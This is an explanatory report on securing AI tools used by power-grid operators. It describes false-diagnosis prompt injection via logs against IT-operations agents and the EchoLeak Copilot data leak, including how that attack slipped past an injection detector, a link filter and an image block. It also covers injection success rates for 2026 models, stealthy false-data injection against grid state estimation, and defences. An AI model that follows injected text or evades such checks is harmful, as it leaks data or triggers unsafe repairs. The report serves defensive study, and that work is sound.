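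These figures count harmful proposals, not break-ins. Another language model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. They did not test whether an engineer would have approved the repairs. The agents often added true facts to the false diagnosis that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who checked those facts would have found them correct, and might then have approved the repair.

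Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, most of which were commands to drop the agent's instructions or play a role. None worked, even on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and in just over half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. The false diagnosis probably works better because it doesn't try to change the agent's task, which is to find a cause and a repair, and the log appears to supply both. Separating data from instructions would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a model that ignored every command in its data could still rely on a false statement there.

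False reports can mislead an agent even if they contain no persuasive text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that recommends software libraries based on how often they have run successfully. If an attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, the agent starts to recommend the malicious one.

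### EchoLeak

Security researchers at Aim Labs also found this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, they showed that an outsider could make it leak confidential information by sending the employee one email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3, which counts as critical.

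When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, it retrieved the outsider's email along with the company's own material. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the researchers had worded it like a normal request to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise one way of writing them. A third safeguard blocked images from unapproved sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

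Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public on 11 June, and said that nobody had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from an AI system in production. Researchers did this to demonstrate the flaw, so the case shows that such an attack was possible but gives little evidence of how often criminals try one. Copilot has had at least one later flaw that let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classes it as command injection, but the short description doesn't explain how an attack would work.

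A leak could hurt a grid operator even if the assistant has no connection to the grid. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information stay useful to attackers for a long time. An office assistant may well have access to all of them.

### How often attacks succeed on 2026 models

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. The main figures on this resistance come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which compares models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's own tests, and VentureBeat has reported on the cards for earlier Claude models.

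| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% on average | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | – |
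| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% without safeguards | 78.6% within 200; 57.1% with safeguards |

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends as much on the number of attempts as on the success rate of each. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for *k* attempts. At 0.2% per attempt, it is 3% for 15 attempts and 86% for 1,000.

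Real attempts are not independent, so the formula tends to overstate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model. One strong attack succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, for which the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some situations resist every version of an attack while others allow it to succeed within a few attempts. Even so, the attack succeeded in most cases when the attacker had 100 attempts.

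Fifteen attempts is very few for someone attacking through a log. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, their program sent 120 requests and got its text into 29 log entries. An outsider can send thousands of requests with almost no effort, though that many might attract attention.

The results also depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. The ranking of models can also change between tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol is the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, but in OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded more often against it than against two others, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). An operator therefore can't choose the safest model from one ranking, especially one in a competitor's system card.

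The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a striking improvement, but by the 3/*n* rule, zero failures in 129 independent scenarios are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2.3% in similar ones, and attackers can look for scenarios unlike those tested. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

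These benchmarks are also a poor guide to how the newest models would handle a false diagnosis. In Pasquini and colleagues' study, this attack worked against agents where ordinary injections failed. An operator who wants to use a 2026 model for IT operations should repeat the attack on that model.

### Filtering and replacing text

A filter is meant to detect malicious text and block it before the model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters against their attack. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. The filters raised no false alarms on clean data, but they missed most of the attacks because they rely on signs of an injection, and a sentence about a server fault has few of them.

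PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The model must still act on those marks for spotlighting to work.

A more reliable approach is to keep outsiders' text away from the model. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsShield that does this. Before the agent goes live, the tool sends a marker word through every input that an outsider can reach and finds the log entries that contain it. It then builds a template for each type of entry, showing which part came from outside. Once the agent is running, the tool replaces that part with a neutral label, such as "User#12" for a username. The same username always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in fifty times. Engineers can still read the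 original log.

None of the earlier attacks succeeded with Pasquini and colleagues' tool in place. To check whether the tool made an agent worse at its normal work, they ran the agent three times on each of twelve fault-handling tasks, with and without the tool. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the tool and 17 of 36 with it. That is encouraging, but the test was small, and the agent failed five of the tasks every time without the tool, so those tasks could not show a drop in performance.

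The tool protects only the entries it has a template for. If a software update adds a new type of log entry, outsiders' text could get through until someone runs the setup again. The approach also relies on outsiders' words being unimportant, which is usually true of web server logs but not of a customer's report of a power cut.

For such reports, the operator could have a separate program reduce each message to a few fixed fields, such as a postcode, a time and a fault chosen from a list. If that program is a language model, it should have no tools, and ordinary software should reject any answer outside the permitted values. The agent would then receive the category "smell of burning" instead of the customer's sentence. This would lose any useful detail that no category covers. Someone could still report a fault that doesn't exist, but could not pass a suggested repair to the agent.

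### Keeping plans apart from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, takes this separation further. One language model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model reads the untrusted data and extracts values from it, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against rules before carrying it out.

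Suppose an employee asks an agent to order a part from the supplier that emailed this morning. The plan is to find the supplier's address in the email and send the order there. An attacker's email could contain a false address, and the second model might well extract it. But if the rules allow orders only to addresses on the operator's list, the software will block the order.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with only restricting which services an agent can use. If the agent is allowed to send emails, an injected instruction can still get it to send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that email because it checks where the contents came from.

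*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, than spotlighting, limiting the agent's tools, or adding reminders of the user's request around the data. It describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. It also notes that in systems with several agents, text planted in a database can travel from one agent to another, so protecting each agent separately may not be enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the software running CaMeL's plans uses a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove that information can't leak between parts of a plan. Microsoft's FIDES, like CaMeL, controls the flow of information instead of trying to recognise attacks.

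Separation works better for tasks with predictable steps than for fault-finding. An agent investigating a failure usually has to see the result of one step before choosing the next, so the first model can't write the whole plan in advance. Pasquini and colleagues similarly argue that defences based on fixed policies don't carry over easily to open-ended work such as incident response.

A false diagnosis can also get through the design because it is treated as ordinary data. If the plan is to find the cause in the log and apply the recommended repair, an attacker can supply both without changing the plan. The rules would have to block the repair, for example by allowing only software versions that the operator's security team has approved. That would block the older program in the website example, but not a harmful choice among approved actions, such as restarting a healthy server at a busy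 time.

### Read-only access and approval

An agent with read-only access can recommend a bad repair but can't carry it out. In their example of how to monitor a maintenance tool, CISA and its partners give the tool read-only access to operational technology (OT) data. This makes repairs somewhat slower, because a person or another system has to make each one. CISA and its partners don't report measurements of the benefit or the delay.

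An agent with read-only access can still leak data. EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through an image in Copilot's answer, even though Copilot could not send emails by itself. An operator should therefore also limit what an agent's output can trigger, for instance by showing answers as plain text and blocking connections to outside addresses.

Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person can spot a bad one. Pasquini and colleagues deliberately chose repairs that resemble common, valid ones. In one of their examples, though, the false diagnosis appeared in the log where a username should have been. An engineer would probably have found that odd in the original entry, but would have had no reason to suspect it from the agent's summary alone. The approval screen should therefore show the log entries behind a recommendation and mark any text that came from outside.

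### Language models in grid control rooms

CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions in OT mainly because of concerns about reliability, so the advice would apply even if nobody attacked the model. A language model can produce a false statement that sounds plausible, and an operator who believes it could run equipment in an unsafe state. It is also hard to explain how a model reached an answer, and the agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation methods are good enough for OT.

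The agencies still accept that language models could help energy companies by supporting decisions, automating routine tasks and helping to plan maintenance. They also advise operators to limit how far any AI can actively control OT without a person involved.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, argues for bringing AI closer to the control room. According to AZoM, PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services to test tools that could help grid operators during storms, wildfires and attacks. Its researchers argue that operators face more data than they can absorb, and that the tools could sort it and present it in a form that helps people make decisions. They also point out that data centres can change their power demand within tens of milliseconds, much faster than a person can react.

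The need to respond in milliseconds is an argument for automatic controls, but not for a language model that advises a person, who needs time to read the advice. A better use for the model is sorting information during a hurricane or wildfire, which develops over hours and may leave operators with hundreds of messages to get through.

PNNL acknowledges that language models make errors and is looking to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit knowledge, here the physics of the grid. That could catch advice that would overload a line, but it would not catch a false report that a crew has finished work on a line, because the report is physically possible. The partnership is still at the testing stage, and the announcement gives no results.

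Companies may also use language models to prepare data that other tools will rely on. At a February 2026 session of Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, participants discussed a pilot in which generative AI would organise old equipment records and fill in gaps, eventually to support predictive maintenance. Ofgem reports that they wanted protection against adversarial inputs, particularly with public language models, and a clear distinction between authoritative records and the AI's inferences. These were the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy. Marking inferences matters because a maintenance tool may otherwise treat an installation date the model invented as fact years later.

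PNNL and the agencies disagree less than they first appear to, because both want a person to make the final decision. It is harder to say when sorting information becomes a safety decision. Suppose a storm produces 500 alerts in an hour and the operator has time to read 50. If a language model ranks a warning about an overheating transformer 300th, the operator won't see it in time, and the effect is the same as a decision to ignore it. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed. A control room could reduce this risk by letting the model summarise and group routine messages while sending safety alarms straight to the operator's screen, by a route the model can't alter.

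## Can measurements be verified before they reach the tool?

An operator can compare a measurement with others from the same system, and can check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it since. An attacker who alters enough meters consistently can get past the comparison. False readings from a blocked rain gauge pass the second check, because the gauge did send them and nobody changed them.

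### Comparing meters with one another

Grid operators have compared readings from different meters for decades. A control centre needs to know how much power is flowing through every line, but meters are slightly inaccurate and sometimes fail. Operators therefore install more meters than they strictly need and calculate the grid state that best fits all the readings, a method called state estimation. Control-room staff use the result to work out what would happen if, for example, a generator broke down. It can also supply load figures used to train a demand-forecasting tool.

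Suppose two identical power lines supply a town, so each carries the same power, *x* megawatts. There is a meter on each line, and a third meter measures the total, 2*x*. Engineers write the relation as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *e* is the list of meter errors, and *H* contains the numbers that link the state to the readings, here (1, 1, 2). If each line carries 10 MW and the meters are exact, the readings are (10, 10, 20). On a real grid, *x* is a long list and *H* is a table with one row for each meter.

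The estimate, *x̂*, is the value that best fits the readings, meaning that it makes the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. For three equally accurate meters, this works out as

*x̂* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + 2*z*₃) / 6

The general formula is *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*, where *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. The remaining gaps, *z* − *Hx̂*, are the residual. If its length (the square root of the sum of the squared gaps) is above a threshold, the operator assumes that at least one reading is bad.

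If the first meter reads 12 instead of 10, the estimate becomes 62/6, or 10.33, which implies readings of 10.33, 10.33 and 20.67. The gaps between the actual and implied readings are 1.67, −0.33 and −0.67, and the length of the residual is 1.83.

Whether 1.83 is too large depends on how accurate the meters usually are. If their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, working meters produce a residual above 1.52 only 1% of the time. A threshold of 1.52 would catch the false reading, but an operator who runs the estimate every five minutes would also get about three false alarms a day.

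To find the bad meter, a program can divide each gap by its usual size, remove the reading with the largest result and estimate again. Here it removes the first meter, and the other two give the correct answer, 10.

This method can fail if two wrong readings agree with each other. Suppose the meters read 12, 10 and 24. The estimate is 11.67, and the largest gap is at the second meter, which is the only correct one. Once the program removes it, the two false readings agree perfectly on 12. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes several methods that engineers developed for such errors, but all of them still relied on the size of the residual to detect a problem.

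### An attack that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter had shown in a 2009 conference paper that an attacker can exploit this. Let *a* be the list of changes the attacker makes, so that the operator receives *z* + *a*. The attacker picks an error *c* to add to the estimate and sets *a* = *Hc*. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

because the terms in front of *c* cancel out. The new residual is

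(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the residual the operator would have had without the attack. The estimate has moved by *c*, but if the true readings would have passed the test, so will the false ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it rejects true readings just as often.

In effect, the attacker sends the readings that the meters would give if the grid were in a different state. With *c* = 2, the town's meters report 12, 12 and 24. The estimate is 12 with no residual, so the operator believes the town is using 24 MW when it is using 20.

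An attacker can also exploit the small errors the test tolerates. If the other two meters are exact, changing only the reading for the total from 20 to 22.6 raises the estimate to 10.87 while keeping the residual just below 1.52. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack and report that it can succeed where the basic one fails.

### What the attacker needs, and how to make it harder

The attacker has to know *H*, which depends on how the grid is connected and the electrical properties of its lines. Maintenance and breakdowns often change the connections, and up-to-date details are normally available only in control centres. The attacker also has to alter the readings, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or on their way to the state estimator.

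In the town, the attacker has to change all three meters to leave no residual. On a large grid, changing a small share of the meters can be enough, because each meter's reading depends only on nearby conditions. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker needed only ten meters to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. If any error would do, an ordinary PC could find a suitable set of four meters in about 110 milliseconds.

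Those figures apply to an attacker who can choose which meters to break into. Someone who can reach only a few particular meters may be unable to carry out a hidden attack. The simulations also used a simplified, linear model of power flow that becomes less accurate on large grids, so the real effect there may be smaller. Liu and colleagues add that experienced control-room staff might notice something odd.

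Operators can make the attack harder by protecting some meters. A hidden attack then has to leave those readings unchanged. If the protected meters are enough to calculate the whole state, no hidden attack is possible, because any *c* other than zero would change at least one of their readings. In the town, one protected meter is enough. The 300-bus grid would need about 300, one for each unknown, and they would have to be in the right places.

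The software also has to account for which meters are protected. Suppose the first meter is protected and correctly reads 10, while an attacker sets the others to 12 and 24. The residual reveals a problem, but the largest gap is at the protected meter. A program that removes the reading with the largest gap will therefore discard the reading the operator has most reason to trust.

Extra sensors also help, especially where the operator has only one meter and no other readings to compare. Liu and colleagues cite work that supplies this comparison using phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed measurements of voltage and current. An extra sensor does not help if it sends its readings through a computer that the attacker already controls.

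The operator can also change the grid's settings on purpose to make the attacker's copy of *H* out of date. Suppose the operator adjusts equipment on the lines so that the second carries twice as much as the first, which makes *H* (1, 2, 3). An attacker who doesn't know this still adds (2, 2, 4) to the readings. The residual is now 0.93 instead of zero, but still below the threshold of 1.52, so the attack works. An attack four times as large would leave a residual of 3.7 and set off the alarm.

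In this example, the change limits how large a hidden attack can be but doesn't prevent small ones. Moving power away from its cheapest route is also expensive, and an attacker who watches the readings for long enough may work out the new settings.

### Signing each reading

Comparing meters works best where physics links the readings tightly, as it does on a power line. No equation gives the exact temperature at one weather station from the temperatures at two others. For such data, the operator can at least check that nobody has altered a reading on its way to the tool.

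A digital signature lets the receiver check whether a reading was changed after the device sent it. The device first calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the message changes. It then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only that device should hold. The receiver checks the signature with a matching public key. If an intruder changes 4 °C to 13 °C along the way, the check fails.

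*AI Data Security* recommends hashes and signatures for data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published the guidance in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and cyber security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers, which makes sense for grid equipment that may stay in service for decades.

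The signature should cover the station's name, the unit, the time and a message number as well as the reading itself. If a station signs only "13", an intruder can record that message on a warm afternoon and send it again on a cold evening, and the signature will still be valid. The added details also help with ordinary faults. For example, if other software puts the current time on an old reading, the signed time will show how old it is.

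A signature protects a reading only after it is signed. If the local controller signs each temperature reading, someone can still tamper with the thermometer or its wiring. If the controller is too old to sign readings and a newer computer further along signs them instead, the unprotected part of the path is longer.

The protection also stops when a program changes the data. For example, the signatures on three temperatures do not cover the mean that the feature program calculates from them. A provenance record can fill this gap by listing which readings went into the mean, which version of the program calculated it and when. The NSA guidance recommends keeping such records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that no single person or organisation can change the history unnoticed. If a technician later finds a broken thermometer, the operator can use the record to identify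 every forecast and retrained model that used its readings.

Authenticated protocols protect the connection between two devices by verifying each device's identity and detecting changes to messages sent between them. Web browsers use one called TLS, which the NSA guidance recommends for data in transit. But a reading may pass through five systems on its way to the forecaster, and an intruder inside one of them can change it between two secure connections. A signature that travels with the reading would expose that change.

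The relays that protect power lines have to react within milliseconds, so engineers may prefer checks based on a secret key that the sender and receiver share, which are quicker than checking signatures. A forecasting tool that runs once an hour has plenty of time to check signatures.

None of these methods helps if the intruder controls the signing device. Borges Hink, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Pilot Demonstration of an Attestation and Anomaly Detection*, recall the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which the attackers broke into control-centre computers and used malware to send commands from there. A check on the commands' origin would have traced them to a genuine control centre.

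### Cyber Grid Guard

Borges Hink and colleagues built Cyber Grid Guard at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, to detect altered measurements and device settings. One such setting determines how much current a relay allows before it disconnects a line. An intruder who changes it could disconnect a healthy line or leave a dangerous one connected.

The system collects voltages, currents, breaker positions, device settings and the timing of network messages. It keeps most of the data in an ordinary database and stores hashes of the data in a ledger copied across several computers. In the second phase of the project, it added new entries to the ledger every second. If someone later edits the database, the hash of the edited data will no longer match the one in the ledger.

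The system also stores hashes of each device's approved settings. When it detects unusual data, it hashes the device's current settings and compares the result with the stored hash. This check detects changes made by either an intruder or an engineer, but doesn't show which of them made the change.

The researchers tested the system on a small-scale replica of a substation, a control centre and customers' meters. They connected commercial relays and meters to a simulator that could create electrical faults too dangerous to cause on a real grid. The experiments covered normal changes in load, cyber events, electrical faults, and a cyber event combined with a fault. eeNews Europe reports that the system can detect simulated attacks and accidental misconfigurations.

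Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since run more tests. Its 2026 announcement, *ORNL-developed cybersecurity framework graduates from lab to electric grid*, describes simulated attacks that flooded the network with traffic or intercepted and altered data. The researchers also ran the system in one of the laboratory's working substations. The announcement describes the system's capabilities as proven but doesn't report how many attacks it missed or how many false alarms it raised. A utility would need both figures before relying on the system.

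Borges Hink and colleagues chose a method called Raft to keep the copies of the shared ledger in agreement, partly because it uses little energy. Raft is designed to handle computers that crash, while other methods are designed to handle computers that an intruder has taken over and that send false messages. If an intruder controls one of the computers that keep the ledger, Raft may therefore offer less protection than the word "blockchain" suggests.

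A single company could probably get much of the benefit from a signed log on a well-protected server. A shared ledger is easier to justify when several companies exchange data and none wants to rely on another's records. GridForge, a start-up that has licensed Cyber Grid Guard, wants to explore this use. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the company will examine whether the system can quickly confirm that customers have cut their electricity use when a utility pays them to. The founder says confirmation now often takes days. Quicker confirmation would also give the invented operator a more reliable record of its household payments, which it needs when it retrains its forecaster.

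The ledger can't correct a reading that was false when it arrived. If an attacker makes the town's meters report 12, 12 and 24, the system will store a hash of those numbers, and later checks will confirm that nobody has changed them.

### Moving data out of the control network

CISA prefers that operators push data out to AI tools, and a firewall can enforce this. A program inside the operational technology (OT) network sends readings to a server outside, and the firewall blocks connections in the other direction. Some operators go further and use a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can physically travel back.

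One-way transfer protects the plant from the tool, but a data diode passes false readings as easily as true ones. The receiver also can't request missing readings, so the sender should number its messages to make gaps visible and perhaps send each one more than once.

The forecast still has to get back to the people or programs that use it. If an engineer reads it on a separate screen and enters the schedule by hand, no data needs to enter the OT network. A tool that adjusts equipment automatically needs a route in. CISA advises operators to treat this route like any other new connection, approving it and sending it through the existing buffer zone between the OT and business networks. The weather forecast also comes from outside, so it is simplest to run the demand forecaster outside the OT network and combine the two kinds of data there.

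### Weather services and other suppliers

An operator that buys its weather data can't inspect the supplier's thermometers or computers. The NSA guidance recommends checking outside data before using them, signing them on arrival, and asking suppliers to certify that their data are free from known tampering. Signing protects against later changes by the operator's staff or by an intruder in its systems, but not against anything that happened before the data arrived.

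Much of this advice was written for large training data sets, and some of it fits live data poorly. A supplier of a fixed data set can publish its hash so that anyone who downloads the data later can check that it hasn't changed. An hourly weather forecast is new every time, so there is no earlier hash to compare it with, and the supplier has to sign each forecast when sending it.

Some training data sets are lists of web addresses, and the guidance describes the risk that someone buys an expired address and replaces the content there. It puts the cost of buying enough addresses to corrupt a data set at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A forecaster has the same weakness if it collects temperatures from a web address that a weather company has stopped using. TLS might not reveal that the address has changed hands, because the new owner could obtain a valid certificate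 for it. Checking for a signature made with the weather company's own key would reveal the change, because the new owner wouldn't have that key.

The operator should check the software and the model as well as the data. Smith and Ingram argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that someone who has broken into a system will often find it easier to tamper with the AI's files than to calculate a subtle change to its inputs. They report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. They recommend checking a model's signature or hash and testing the model in isolation before use. The signature shows who supplied the model, but the operator still has to decide whether to trust that supplier.

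When a supplier's data start to look different, the operator needs to find out why. The speed of the change is a weak guide, although the NSA guidance suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and sudden ones more likely to be an attack. The false transformer readings raised the baseline by 49 °C gradually, over four days. A feed that switches from miles to kilometres, one of the guidance's own examples of drift, changes suddenly without any attack. The operator could settle that case faster by phoning the supplier than by running any statistical test.

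### Genuine sensors that send false readings

A signature proves that a particular device sent a reading and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading is right. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials (signed records of a file's origin and edits), which can't show on their own whether the content is "true".

Falsifying measurements at the sensor can take little skill. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado reports in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that farmers Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers took part in a scheme to tamper with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Federal crop insurance paid farmers when rainfall was below normal, so the conspirators made it look as though less rain had fallen. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached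 and tipped over the buckets that collected the water. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

Both men pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, which remain allegations except where the guilty pleas cover them.

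Encryption, signatures and a ledger would not have prevented this fraud. Gauges of this type measure rainfall by counting how many times a small bucket fills and tips. If silicone blocks the gauge or someone cuts the wire to the counter, the count stays at zero, just as it does in dry weather. The station could have signed that zero and sent it over a secure connection, and the message would have passed every check.

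According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the fraud came to light when weather experts noticed that gauges at official stations were recording almost no rain or snow on stormy days, which they had never seen before. The storm clouds passing over the stations were separate evidence that the conspirators couldn't tamper with.

Some time passed before anyone acted on the evidence, and by then the false data had spread to other uses. 9NEWS reports that one of the damaged gauges was at an airport in La Junta and belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration. A National Weather Service official told 9NEWS that forecasters use real-time rainfall data from such gauges to warn of heavy rain and flash floods. The farmers wanted insurance money, but the false readings could also affect anyone who relied on those warnings.

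The case did not involve AI, and tampering with a thermometer would take a different method from tampering with a rain gauge, but the invented operator has the same weak point. Someone could lower the demand forecast by putting a small heater next to a thermometer, without touching a computer. Fences, cameras and regular visits by technicians are therefore part of data security. CISA also suggests training staff to check an AI tool's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. An engineer who walks to work through frost, for example, has reason to question a reading of 13 °C.

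### Taking the median of three stations

The operator can also reduce the damage from one false station by using the median (the middle value) of the three temperatures instead of the mean. In the original attack on the regional forecaster, where an intruder changed one of three 4 °C readings to 13 °C, the median would have stayed at 4 °C and the forecast would have been correct.

The table compares the two methods in five cases. It assumes that the operator has trained a separate version of the model for each method, and that demand changes by 20 MW per degree in both.

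| True temperatures | Readings the forecaster receives | Error using the mean | Error using the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 °C | 13, 4, 4 °C | 60 MW too low | None |
| 4, 7, 10 °C | 13, 7, 10 °C | 60 MW too low | 60 MW too low |
| 4, 7, 10 °C | 25, 7, 10 °C | 140 MW too low | 60 MW too low |
| 4, 4, 4 °C | 13, 13, 4 °C | 120 MW too low | 180 MW too low |
| 4, 4, 4 °C | 7, 7, 7 °C | 60 MW too low | 60 MW too low |

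If one of three stations reports a false temperature, the median lies between the two true readings, however extreme the false one is. The protection is best when the true temperatures are close together. When they are 4, 7 and 10 °C, an attacker who controls the coldest station can raise the median from 7 to 10 °C. A cold front crossing the region would spread the temperatures out like this and also make an unusual forecast look less suspicious.

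If two of the three stations report the same false value, the median is worse than the mean because it equals that false value. When all three readings rise by the same amount, as in the 36 MW attack on the district forecaster, the median moves as far as the mean. The median is also slightly less accurate in normal weather because it leaves out real differences between places. If only one station has turned very cold, the people near it will still turn up their heating.

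For random faults, three stations are a big improvement on one. If each station gives a wrong reading in 1% of hours and the faults are independent, at least one station will be wrong in about 260 hours a year, but two or more will be wrong at once in fewer than three hours a year. Five stations would tolerate two false readings instead of one.

However, faults and attacks often affect several sensors together. The Colorado conspirators tampered with several gauges, and if they had blocked two of any three, the median would have shown no rain. Three thermometers owned by the same weather company may share a software update, a network connection or an administrator's password, so a single mistake or intruder could alter all three readings.

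The operator should therefore look for stations with different owners and different connections, even if some are less accurate. A cheap thermometer on the roof of the control centre would be useful. If one company's three stations all reported the same false temperature, the median of the four readings would still be false, but staff could see that the roof thermometer disagreed.

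## How can operators tell that inputs or outputs have gone wrong?

A false temperature reading can be within range, correctly signed and in line with the other stations. If it reaches the forecaster, the operator has to notice the problem from its effects. Control-room staff can watch the tool's inputs, its forecasts, the errors in those forecasts and the actions that follow, but these give warning at very different times.

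Suppose the invented operator runs its regional forecaster at noon on Monday to predict Tuesday's hourly demand. The table shows when staff could first learn that the forecast for 6 to 7 pm is too low.

| What staff watch | Earliest warning | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Monday morning, as readings arrive | False readings that look like ordinary weather |
| Forecasts | Noon on Monday, by comparison with a simpler forecast | Errors no larger than the usual gap between the two |
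| Actions | Monday afternoon, when the schedule goes out | A harmful schedule that resembles a normal one |
| Forecast errors | 7 pm on Tuesday, when the meters have recorded the hour | Little, but the shortage has already happened |

The simpler forecast could be demand at the same hour last week. The 60 MW error from one altered station will often stand out if the two forecasts are usually within 40 MW of each other, but it won't if gaps of 80 MW are common.

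Forecast errors are the most direct evidence, but operators can't fully score a day-ahead forecast until the day is over. Errors early in the day can still help. If staff see by 6 am that the forecast has been too low ever since midnight, they have time before the evening peak to start a plant that takes eight hours to come online.

A maintenance tool's warnings may never be scored, so the operator has to rely more on watching its inputs and recommendations. An AI agent's actions are worth counting. If an agent normally opens five repair tickets a day and has opened 80 by lunchtime, it needs attention even if its summaries look normal.

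### Comparing new data with old data

One way to watch the inputs is to check whether the mix of values has changed. Lenders use a measure called the population stability index (PSI) to see whether new applicants resemble earlier ones, and it works for temperatures too. The operator sorts readings into bands and compares the share in each band, *q*ᵢ, with the share in an earlier reference period, *p*ᵢ:

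PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Each band adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if the share has gone up or down. Here is an invented example for one January.

| Temperature | Share in earlier Januaries | Share this January | Added to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 °C | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0 to 5 °C | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| 5 to 10 °C | 40% | 50% | 0.022 |
| Above 10 °C | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

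The total is 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this January falls just short of a large change. The cause may just be a mild month. If a station had started sending temperatures in Fahrenheit, the index would be much higher, because almost all its readings would land in the top band.

The rule of thumb is a poor fit for weather. Even if nothing has changed, chance gives an average PSI of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of independent recent readings. A month has 720 hours, but neighbouring hours have similar weather. If those hours are equivalent to only about 30 independent readings, chance gives a PSI of about 0.1 with four bands and about 0.3 with ten. The operator should set the alarm level using its own data from past Januaries.

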